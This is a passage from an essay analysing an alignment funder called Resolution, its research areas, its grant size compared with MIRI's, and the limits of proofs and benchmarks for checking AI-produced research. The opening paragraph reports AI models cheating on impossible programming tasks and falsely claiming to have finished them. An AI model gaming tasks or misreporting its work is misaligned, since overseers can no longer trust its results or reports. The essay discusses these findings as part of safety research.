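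Existing models already give some reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false proofs, and tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but this may become harder as the work becomes more complicated.

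Even correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Ten papers might each provide evidence that a new model is safe while all relying on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may be undermined, so together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers. AIs that do research are especially likely to share assumptions because many of them are copies of one model.

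The same problem could defeat Resolution's two filters. Suppose that 50 of the 900 false results in the earlier example rest on a bad definition of "safe" that neither experiments nor proofs would expose. All 50 pass both filters, along with about 8 of the other false results. The final set contains 81 true results and 58 false ones, so only 58% of it is true, even though a computer could check every proof in it and find no errors.

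### What AI's mathematical results settle

In 2026 AI solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and computers have checked the proofs for several of them. This is strong evidence for part of Resolution's case. In 2016 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone could produce enough difficult proofs in time, because an outside reviewer thought only about 20 people had the background to start a project like Fallenstein and Kumar's. A shortage of people who can prove things is now a much weaker reason not to fund theory.

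The results are less informative about whether AI can do alignment theory as a whole. A famous conjecture is already a precise question, and mathematicians agreed long ago on what would count as an answer. Alignment researchers often lack a precise question and must first do the fuzzy work of defining terms such as "agent" or "safe" so that a theorem about them applies to a real system. Resolution accepts that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that AI does not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. It expresses uncertainty about whether automation will work in time.

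AI can also make progress without theory when success is easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI work on ten known problems that public benchmarks or automated tests can detect. It compares the results with those of 28 people who had each worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on the relevant problem. It warns that the findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Benchmarks can therefore filter results, as proofs can, but both require someone to decide first what to measure or prove.

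Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment is easier to get right if it depends on fewer pieces of evidence, because there are fewer hidden connections to account for. Their own argument therefore gives theory one advantage, since a theorem that covers a whole class of situations could replace many separate experiments and let people spend their limited time examining a few assumptions closely. This is a good reason to fund some theory alongside experiments, though it depends on theorists finding assumptions that real systems come close to meeting, which none of them has yet done for the most advanced models.

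### How much of this reaches agent foundations

Resolution's grant is about eleven times the $14.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in its four general-support grants. Its $108 million base alone is more than seven times that amount. The whole Alignment Project, at about $36 million, is less than a quarter the size of Resolution's grant.

Very little of the money is specifically for the kind of research MIRI used to do. Resolution lists five areas that interest it:

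- scalable oversight, including debate between AI systems
- learning theory
- heuristic arguments, which try to explain what a model knows or estimate how often it will fail
- game theory
- personas, meaning stable patterns in how a model behaves.

Agent foundations is one of three topics under game theory, which is one of Resolution's areas. Resolution plans to start with only some of the areas, depending on which research directors it can hire, and has not promised to divide its money equally. If it did divide the $160 million equally among the areas, and the game theory money equally among its topics, agent foundations would get $10.7 million, or $7.2 million with only the base. Either sum would be several times what SFF recommended for the theorists in 2025, but less than Open Philanthropy gave MIRI.

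It also wants something different from agent foundations than MIRI did. Its founders hope to apply ideas from long-term theoretical programmes to existing language models, perhaps combined with methods for supervising AI. MIRI had hoped to understand agents well enough that people could build a different, more transparent kind of system.

Resolution could help the small groups or weaken them. Its grant includes a small budget for funding outside research, and it plans to encourage other donors to support smaller organisations. But experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and Resolution will pay much more than nonprofits and universities usually do. It does not currently plan to train people who need a lot of mentoring, so it may hire researchers away from groups like CORAL without training replacements.
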